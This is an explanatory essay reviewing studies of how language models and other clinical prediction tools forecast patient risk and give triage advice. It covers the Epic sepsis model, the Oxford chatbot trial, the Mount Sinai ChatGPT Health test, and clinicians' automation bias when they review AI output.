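All four models leaned toward caution, but by different amounts. A woman who was going to develop diabetes would have been six times as likely to receive false reassurance from the smaller Llama model as from the smaller Qwen model.

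These models date from 2024 and had to answer without reasoning first. Newer models that reason before answering may weigh the consequences of a decision better. The study also covered only one disease. A simple way around the problem is to ask the model only for a probability and compare it with the patient's threshold separately. This works if the probability is accurate and refers to the right situation.

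### Forecasts learned from past care

The *p* in the formula is Ruth's risk if she stays at home. Hospital records rarely contain that number, because they describe people who came in and received care.

Suppose that 1,000 people with a certain pattern of symptoms came to a hospital. Doctors treated 950 of them, and 2% of those (19 people) had a heart attack. The doctors missed the other 50, who were otherwise similar, and 30% of those (15 people) had one. A model that learned from these records would forecast the overall rate of 3.4%, which is low only because nearly everyone was treated. That forecast would be perfectly calibrated for the hospital's future patients as long as its doctors kept working the same way. But someone at home with the same symptoms would compare 3.4% with a threshold of 4.8% and stay there, untreated, at a risk of 30%.

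The answers to questions about treatment depend partly on what doctors decide. One question in the test by Turtel and colleagues was whether a patient would start vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A "no" may mean that the patient's blood pressure stayed high enough, that the doctor preferred to give fluids, or that the patient had refused intensive treatment and died without it. A patient who reads "10% chance of a breathing tube" will probably take it as a statement about her lungs, but her chance would be higher at a hospital where doctors intubate early, even if her lungs were the same.

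Some newer models separate the patient's condition from the treatment. In *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) divided hospital stays into six-hour blocks and recorded test results and vital signs separately from five classes of medication. Their model can simulate how one patient's condition would develop with different drugs. The researchers warn against reading these simulations as effects of treatment, so they don't reliably show a patient what would happen without it. Doctors give vasopressors to the sickest patients, so a model can learn to associate the drugs with death and then simulate a worse future for anyone who receives them.

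*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) recommends prediction under intervention, which estimates a patient's outcome under a specified treatment. The person at home would then see two figures, 30% without treatment and 2% with it, and could make a sensible decision. These estimates ideally come from randomized trials. With ordinary records, researchers have to adjust for everything that influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the outcome, and they can't be certain that the records contain it all.

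### Self-fulfilling forecasts

Forecasts can change treatment as well as reflect it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes how such changes can harm patients while making the model look more accurate.

In one hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer to ease their symptoms. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only the patients with the best forecast of surviving six months. The forecast is based on the tumor's growth rate, since patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most.

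Suppose 500 patients have slow-growing tumors and 500 have fast-growing ones. Patients with slow-growing tumors have a 60% chance of surviving six months with or without radiotherapy. Patients with fast-growing tumors have a 40% chance with radiotherapy and a 20% chance without it. The model learned from past patients, all of whom had radiotherapy, so it forecasts 60% for the first group and 40% for the second.

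| | Everyone treated | Only patients with slow-growing tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing (forecast 60%) | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Survivors, fast-growing (forecast 40%) | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.10 |

The new policy causes 100 deaths within six months, yet both the AUROC and the Brier score improve. The model's ranking looks better because the patients it ranked lowest now do even worse.

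Checking calibration does show that something has changed, because only 20% of the patients with a 40% forecast survive. But the usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent outcomes. It would then forecast 20% for fast-growing tumors, its calibration error would return to zero, and the case for withholding radiotherapy would look stronger. Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same cycle in intensive care, where a machine can add oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. In their hypothetical case, a model gives a patient with failing lungs and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves the machine for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient dies without it. After retraining on such deaths, the model forecasts 0% for similar patients. The machine may have improved by then, but no one will have tried it on them.

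A useful forecast can look inaccurate because it prompted treatment that prevented the predicted harm. Suppose that a model gives 100 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a 40% risk of dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond with fluids and steroids, and only 15 develop it. The model then appears to have overestimated the risk almost threefold, and a hospital that judged it by accuracy alone might switch it off.

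Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a forecast that guides treatment is well calibrated both before and after its introduction, then either nobody's treatment changed or the changes didn't affect the outcome. Such a forecast hasn't improved patients' treatment, though they may still want it for other reasons, such as planning their last months. The proof covers a simple setting with two types of patient, in which doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one. Real care is more complicated, and the researchers leave more complex settings for later work. In their simulations, though, harmful self-fulfilling forecasts appeared without unusually strong treatment effects.

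A patient's own decision can also make a forecast self-fulfilling. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) lists four conditions for this, which are roughly as follows: someone believes the prediction (credibility), they act on it (employment), the action affects the outcome (employment sensitivity), and the prediction comes true (realization). A patient with a fast-growing tumor who reads "40%" on her phone could meet all four by turning down radiotherapy. As a partial remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. A hospital could try this with its own forecasts, but its records may not show that a chatbot influenced the patient's choice.

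### The Epic sepsis model

Several of these problems appeared in a sepsis predictor that Epic, the health-records company, released in 2018. It uses a regression formula, not a language model, to repeatedly calculate a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, and its alerts go to hospital staff. Epic built it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

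*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model's AUROC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics. Part of the gap between Epic's results and the study's came from how Epic defined sepsis. One of the researchers says Epic relied on billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

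The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this affected the model's accuracy in 77,582 hospital stays at the same health system. They calculated accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

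| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered tests or treatment for it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so an alarm before staff had begun to act was about as informative as picking a patient at random. Early scores were also based on less data, which may partly explain why they were less accurate. Still, much of the model's apparent predictive ability seems to have come from the tests and drugs that staff had already ordered. A forecast made at home would lack this information, because no doctor has yet ordered them.

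Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. This version is a different type of model, a large set of decision trees, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. It uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that Epic says did not exist when it developed the first version. The inputs still include medications that staff have given, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

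Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the new version through 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only scores from before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The original version ran in the background without sending alerts and did worse at every site. This comparison also bears on the low AUROC from 2021. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that such a result can be a side effect of successful alerts, which prevent the events they predict. In the 2026 study, any such effect should have lowered mainly the AUROC of the new version, the only one sending alerts, yet the new version still did better than the original.

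Most of its alarms were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 29, 35 and 37 at the other three systems. A score of 20 would therefore set off an alarm at Michigan but not at the other three, so a patient who saw the score without knowing the hospital's threshold couldn't tell what to do about it.

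In the second validation, too, alerts could help create the cases they predicted. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics, and an alert could prompt staff to do both. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy, although the sepsis rate did not noticeably change after the new version arrived. They did not test whether the model saves lives. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organizations were using the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

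## What happens when patients consult a model alone?

Someone who consults a chatbot at home has to supply the facts and decide alone what to do with the answer, unlike the hospital staff who receive Epic's sepsis alerts. The main studies of how well this works tested diagnosis and triage advice, not forecasts.

### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Participants read short medical scenarios, imagined they were the patient, and had to decide which health service they needed (triage) and which conditions might explain the symptoms (diagnosis).

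The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each talked to a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person completed up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers.

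Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which included gallstones, pneumonia and a common cold, and revised them until they agreed on the right action for each. The five possible actions ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions for each scenario. The scenarios also included unimportant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

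The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, without a human in between.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned a relevant condition, talking to a participant | Chose the right action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants did far worse than the models alone. In all three chatbot groups, fewer than 34.5% of the answers named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right action. The control group chose the right action about as often but named a relevant condition more often, over 40% of the time according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were.

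Relevant conditions were lost at two points. On average, the models named one in 95% of cases when they worked alone, but mentioned one in only 69% of their conversations with participants. In at least 34% of all conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the participant left it out of the final answer. This was an easy mistake to make, because only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

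Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to see why information went missing. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary details, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant with the gallstones scenario who reported severe stomach pain lasting an hour, but not where it was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. The models also made mistakes. One gave an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, recommended Australia's emergency line.

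### Two accounts of one headache

Two participants received the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, and both consulted GPT-4o. One described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down, and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised painkillers and rest in a dark room. The other also mentioned the stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but called the headache the worst ever and said it had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised this person to go to the emergency room or call emergency services.

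Andrew Bean, who led the study, told The Star that "very, very small words make very big differences". But the words in this case carried medical information, because a sudden start is a typical sign of this kind of bleed, and the participant who got the wrong advice had left it out. GPT-4o was right to treat the two messages differently. However, the first person's stiff neck and sensitivity to light were already reasons for concern, so it should have asked how quickly the headache had started, as a doctor would have, instead of reassuring them.

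### Would a newer model have helped?

According to The Star, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the study tested a version of GPT-4o that the company had since phased out. Citing internal data, the spokesperson said that today's models are much better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

The objection is fair for the GPT-4o figures. But better medical knowledge could have improved the diagnoses only a little, because the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario. Triage had more room for improvement, since even GPT-4o chose the wrong action in about a third of cases when working alone. Follow-up questions would directly address missing details and might have saved the first headache patient. They would do less for participants who were told the right condition but didn't use it. The sixfold increase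 is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because a sixfold rise could be from 2% to 12% or from 15% to 90%.

Only a test with people can show whether people now get better results. Bean and colleagues checked two common substitutes, and neither predicted the results of their trial with people. The models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about conditions for which fewer than 20% of participants had succeeded. Patients simulated by GPT-4o chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human results. They also identified the condition in different scenarios than real people did.

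None of the trial's participants were ill, a limitation that newer models would not remove. A real patient can notice things about her own pain that no written scenario mentions, but she may also be too frightened to describe them well, so the results could be better or worse in real life. In KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, Robert Wachter, a doctor at UC San Francisco, says the advice is "substantially better than nothing". The trial can't test this view because its control group had access to the internet.

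### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health's triage recommendations from January 9 to 11, 2026, just after the product launched. No patients took part. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) lists the underlying model as gpt-5-mini in its thinking mode.

The test had 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added objective data such as lab results and vital signs. Three physicians independently chose the right level of care for each text, using published guidelines. For half of the texts they accepted two neighboring levels. The researchers then wrote 16 variants of each text by changing the patient's race and gender, adding a remark that might sway the chatbot's judgement, and adding an obstacle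 to getting care. This gave 960 answers. Half of them were for texts with a single right level:

| Right level of care | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

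The bottom row covers only two illnesses, though the press reported it as a failure to recognize half of all emergencies. The chatbot under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone with diabetes, in 5 of 32.

After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right, though OpenAI may have updated the model by then. Across the six illnesses, the under-triage rate is 33 in 192, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% measures how often the chatbot would miss a real emergency, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers chose. The same reviewer pointed out that most of the changes across the 16 variants had little effect on the answers, so the chatbot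 faced far fewer than 960 independent tests.

In the emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed, the danger lay in how the patient might be a few hours later, but it judged how the patient was at that moment. A stroke, by contrast, already looks like an emergency. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite four doses from an inhaler, and in the version with test results, the carbon dioxide level suggested that the patient's breathing was starting to fail. ChatGPT Health treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In the ketoacidosis case, it often named the condition correctly but treated the patient's ability to sip fluids as reassuring. Ramaswamy described this pattern as "waiting for the emergency to become undeniable", according to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* (2026).

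The chatbot was also unreliable in responding to suicidal thoughts. It is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line, but did so in only 41 of 224 answers. In one scenario, the banner always appeared when the text gave symptoms alone, but never when it also included lab results and vital signs.

### Was the test unfair?

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". Word & Brown reports that OpenAI also said people are meant to ask follow-up questions and give more context, and that only a limited number of users had access at the time. The study's prompt was unusual because it told the chatbot to rely only on the message and choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first.

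Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much this mattered. They gave the same 60 texts, without the 16 variants, to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the original prompt and three alternatives, some of them reworded to sound like a patient. For the four asthma and ketoacidosis texts behind the 52% figure, the six models together gave these results:

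| Wording | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, as in the Mount Sinai test | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 50% |
| Patient-style | One letter | 21% |

The 17% under-triage rate doesn't show that these models are safer than ChatGPT Health. ChatGPT Health gave four answers to the same texts without the variants, and one was an under-triage. Four answers are too few to distinguish its rate from 17%.

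The 50% is less alarming than it looks because all the under-triaged answers in that row told the patient to see a doctor the same day. A typical reply to the ketoacidosis patient said to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or if checking was impossible. The scoring considered only the main recommendation, so this reply counted as a failure to send the patient to the emergency department. Across all 60 patient-style texts, about 60% of the free-text answers similarly depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

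OpenAI is therefore right that the result depends heavily on the format. But the replication doesn't show that chatbots give better advice when they can answer freely. The six models' accuracy over all 60 texts was 78.7% with patient-style wording and free answers, compared with 81.8% with the original prompt. A separate experiment on a different asthma case found the opposite effect. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 75 of their free-text answers, but in only 10 of 75 when they had to choose a letter.

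Doctors may also disagree about the asthma case, which accounts for most of the headline figure. A physician who checked a sample of the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the emergency department was the only acceptable choice for someone who could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses.

Neither test of these texts let the patient reply, so neither tested OpenAI's point about follow-up questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask questions before giving advice. This would test the model more fairly, but it would probably overstate how well the model and a real patient do together. Participants in the Oxford trial could send as many messages as they liked and still did poorly, while simulated patients did better than real ones.

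### Advice that changes with the patient's tone

Patients with the same symptoms can also describe them differently. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested whether this changes triage advice. They collected 1,954 cases from sources such as medical exams and patients' posts on Reddit. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the cases with the patient's gender swapped or removed, and to rewrite some in a more emotional or more hesitant tone. For each text, five models answered yes or no on whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, and needed a test or referral. Ten physicians answered the same questions for about a third of the cases, and the majority vote of three physicians on the original text counted as the right answer.

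GPT-4o was the most accurate model on the original texts, at 91.7%, compared with 90.5% for the physicians. Its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the texts were rewritten in a more emotional tone. Some rewrites may have changed the medical meaning as well as the tone, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. The table shows the average change over all four kinds of rewriting.

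| | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians had an advantage because the researchers kept only the cases on which the physicians were stable, so the differences between the models are more informative. A patient who used DeepSeek-R1-32B would have received much less consistent advice than one who used GPT-4o, and could not have known this from a single answer. MedGemma-27B was the most stable but also the least accurate on the original texts. All five models are older, so the sizes of these changes may not apply to current chatbots.

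Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health also advised 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. When a text had two acceptable levels of care, adding a remark meant to sway the model raised the share of changed answers from 3.3% to 13.3%. Race and gender had no statistically significant effect, but there were too few errors to rule out a substantial one.

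Two other widely covered warnings have less bearing on forecasts. For a study in *BMJ Open*, researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each, using the versions available in February 2025. About half of the answers were poor, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The questions covered general health topics such as vaccines and nutrition, and the researchers designed them to push the chatbots toward misinformation (BMJ, 2026), so the error rate for ordinary questions could be much lower. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, named AI chatbots in medicine the most significant health technology hazard for 2026, according to Science News. That ranking covers use by doctors as well as patients, and it is based on expert judgement rather than a measured rate of harm.

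### From triage advice to a percentage

None of these studies tested a model's estimate of the probability of a future event, so their error rates can't be applied to forecasts. A triage recommendation combines a risk estimate with a decision threshold, so a wrong recommendation could come from an error in either. When ChatGPT Health recognized ketoacidosis and still advised waiting a day or two, it may have underestimated the chance that the patient would collapse overnight, or it may have estimated that chance correctly and set the threshold too high. Only the first error would also make a numerical forecast wrong.

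In the Mount Sinai test, the chatbot rated its confidence in each triage choice. Its confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues told a reviewer that this difference was no longer significant once they compared answers to the same text. GPT-5.5 Thinking's confidence was about as uninformative in the Antalya study of brain bleeds, although its risk percentages were reasonably well calibrated. So a patient shouldn't trust a forecast more because the chatbot reports high confidence, but uninformative confidence scores don't show that the forecast itself is bad.

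The problem of missing information does carry over to forecasts, as Ruth's chest pressure illustrates. Suppose 1,000 people with similar chest pressure consult a chatbot, and 40 of them will have a heart attack within two days if they stay at home. The pressure spreads to the left arm in 250 of the 1,000, including 20 of the 40.

| What the chatbot knows | Heart attacks | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
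| Chest pressure only | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |
| The pressure spreads to the arm | 20 of 250 | 8% |
| The pressure does not spread to the arm | 20 of 750 | 2.7% |

Ruth's arm aches, but she thinks she slept on it badly and doesn't mention it to the chatbot. Without that information, the best forecast the chatbot can give her is 4%. This is below her 4.8% threshold for seeking care, so she stays at home, although her risk given the arm pain is 8%. If the chatbot assumes that she would have mentioned any arm pain, its forecast will be even lower, at 2.7%. A calibration check on everyone who sends a message like hers wouldn't reveal the problem with the 4% forecast, so the chatbot would have to ask about her arm.

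Tests on hospital records, such as the one by Turtel and colleagues, largely avoid this difficulty because clinicians wrote the notes after examining the patient and asking their own questions. A model that forecasts well from such notes may do worse with what patients choose to type, and the Oxford trial suggests the gap could be large.

Tone probably affects percentage forecasts too, but the yes-or-no answers in *Sense and Sensitivity* don't measure how much. Even a small shift would matter if it moved Ruth's forecast across her threshold. Developers could measure the shift by asking for the same forecast in several tones and comparing the percentages.

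Ruth's ten-year forecast depends less on how she describes herself, because most of its inputs can come from her connected record. In the Mount Sinai test, objective data raised ChatGPT Health's accuracy on texts with a single right answer from 54.6% to 77.9%, mainly by preventing unnecessary alarms. The data did not help with the two missed emergencies, which ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 56% of answers with the data and 47% without. Each rate comes from only 32 answers, so the difference may be due to chance.

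## Does review by a clinician catch the errors?

Suppose a doctor reviews Ruth's 4% forecast for her chest pressure before she sees it. The doctor could phone her, ask whether the pain spreads, learn that her arm aches and send her to the hospital. Or the doctor could read a tidy summary, see nothing wrong with 4% and approve it in ten seconds, which would also count as expert oversight.

### What a clinician can add

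The arm pain is missing from the record, and including it doubles Ruth's forecast. An examination can turn up other missing facts. Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have missed it without an AI tool that double-checks her work, but the tool can check only what she types, so it depended on what she heard through her stethoscope.

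A clinician can also check that the model fits the patient. Researchers built SCORE2, the European heart-risk calculator, for people without heart disease, so it would underestimate the risk for someone whose old heart attack is recorded only in a scanned letter. A doctor can take the patient's aims into account too, and give different advice on the same 8% risk to a frail patient who would refuse most treatments.

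Finally, a clinician can take responsibility for the result. In *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, Xie, Liu and Liu expect doctors to spend more time weighing clinical evidence and patients' values against chatbot output that patients bring to appointments. They warn that it becomes less clear who is accountable when the harmful advice came from outside the clinic.

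A reviewer who sees only the model's draft and the record it used can check the reasoning but cannot discover a symptom missing from both, such as arm pain. In *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care*, Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026) doubt that ordinary review is enough for forecasts. They put prognosis and triage in the highest of three risk tiers, alongside drug dosing, and consider language models inappropriate for these tasks outside closely governed research or pilots. The tiers reflect the consensus of six experts and have not yet been tested in a trial.

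### Automation bias

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the doctor acts on a wrong suggestion, for example by approving Ruth's 4% forecast. In an error of omission, the doctor fails to do something, such as ask about her arm, because the software didn't prompt it.

Clinicians missed machine errors before language models existed. *Black Box Warning*, a paper about AI in infectious-disease consultations, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had wrongly labeled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10%.

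*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar experiment with 27 radiologists, who rated how suspicious mammograms looked. They believed the suggestions they saw came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

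*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of diagnosis, not forecasting. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

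| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 |

These averages understate the effect of a single wrong suggestion, because half of the second group's suggestions were right. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, reasoning scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The averages also include physicians who never saw the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. In real use, errors would be much rarer than one case in two, and doctors used to good advice might be even less likely to notice a bad suggestion.

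*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes an earlier randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

Warnings may help physicians who review a model's advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case, averaged from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

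Planted errors are easy for this kind of warning to catch, though, because the researchers inserted them by hand and other models were not especially likely to make the same mistake. If Ruth leaves out her arm pain, all the models lack that fact, and the light could still be green.

Wrong predictions can also do little damage when clinicians review them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists diagnosed tissue samples with AI help. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 of those (0.2% of all readings) the pathologist made a harmful error by adopting it. The pathologists could check each prediction against the tissue, but nobody can check a forecast this way until the event happens or the forecast period ends.

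### Errors that reviewers add

Reviewers can also make a correct forecast wrong. Suppose a model makes 10,000 forecasts and 500 are wrong, meaning they fall on the wrong side of the patient's decision threshold. Suppose also that reviewers catch 60% of the wrong forecasts but make 2% of the correct ones wrong.

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong from the start | 500 | 200 |
| Right, then spoiled by a reviewer | – | 190 |
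| All wrong forecasts | 500 | 390 |

Reviewers caught 60% of the errors, but review reduced the total number of errors by only 22% because reviewers also changed some correct forecasts to wrong ones. They did this to a small share of the correct forecasts, but there were 19 times as many correct forecasts as wrong ones, so even a small share added many errors.

More generally, let *e* be the share of forecasts that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and *s* the share of right ones they spoil. After review, the share that is wrong is

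*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

Review lowers the error rate only when *e* is greater than *s*/(*c* + *s*). For the reviewers above, the break-even point is 0.02/0.62, or 3.2%. If the model improved to a 3% error rate, the same reviewers would raise the number of errors in 10,000 forecasts from 300 to 314.

Real reviewers may have worse rates than these. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each, mainly about diagnosis and treatment. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

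This is a clear success for CORA as an adviser. But the same 736 decisions look different if the physicians are treated as reviewers of CORA. The study's figures imply the following results:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 577 | 67 |
| Wrong | 92 | 31 | 61 |
| All | 736 | 608 | 128 |

CORA alone would have made 92 errors, and the physicians who used it made 128. They avoided 34% of CORA's errors but made errors in 10% of cases where CORA was right. At those rates, review would reduce errors only if the model was wrong more than 24% of the time.

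The comparison is somewhat unfair to the physicians, because they were asked to answer questions, not to approve CORA's answers. In 61 of the 67 cases where CORA was right and the final answer was wrong, the physician had already chosen a wrong answer and did not switch to CORA's. A reviewer who had not already chosen an answer might overrule fewer good forecasts, but might also catch fewer bad ones.

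CORA's citations had both benefits and drawbacks. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA was wrong. Physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought a citation supported CORA, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. The researchers did not assign citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, a reference to a reputable guideline beside Ruth's 4% could discourage a doctor from questioning that figure.

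Counting all errors equally also ignores differences in harm. Suppose false reassurance is 20 times as harmful as a needless alarm. If the 300 errors that reviewers corrected in the first example were false reassurances and the 190 they introduced were needless alarms, the review prevented far more harm than it caused. If they instead corrected 300 needless alarms and introduced 190 false reassurances, the review did more harm than good, even though the total number of errors fell.

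### When the model alone scores higher

Other studies have found that a model working alone can outscore doctors who use it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial of diagnosis with GPT-4, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, summarized in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The 50 physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group.

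*AI Consilium* reports more favorable results from two later trials of physicians working with AI. In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial on diagnosis, AI help improved physicians' results whether it came as a first or a second opinion. But physicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

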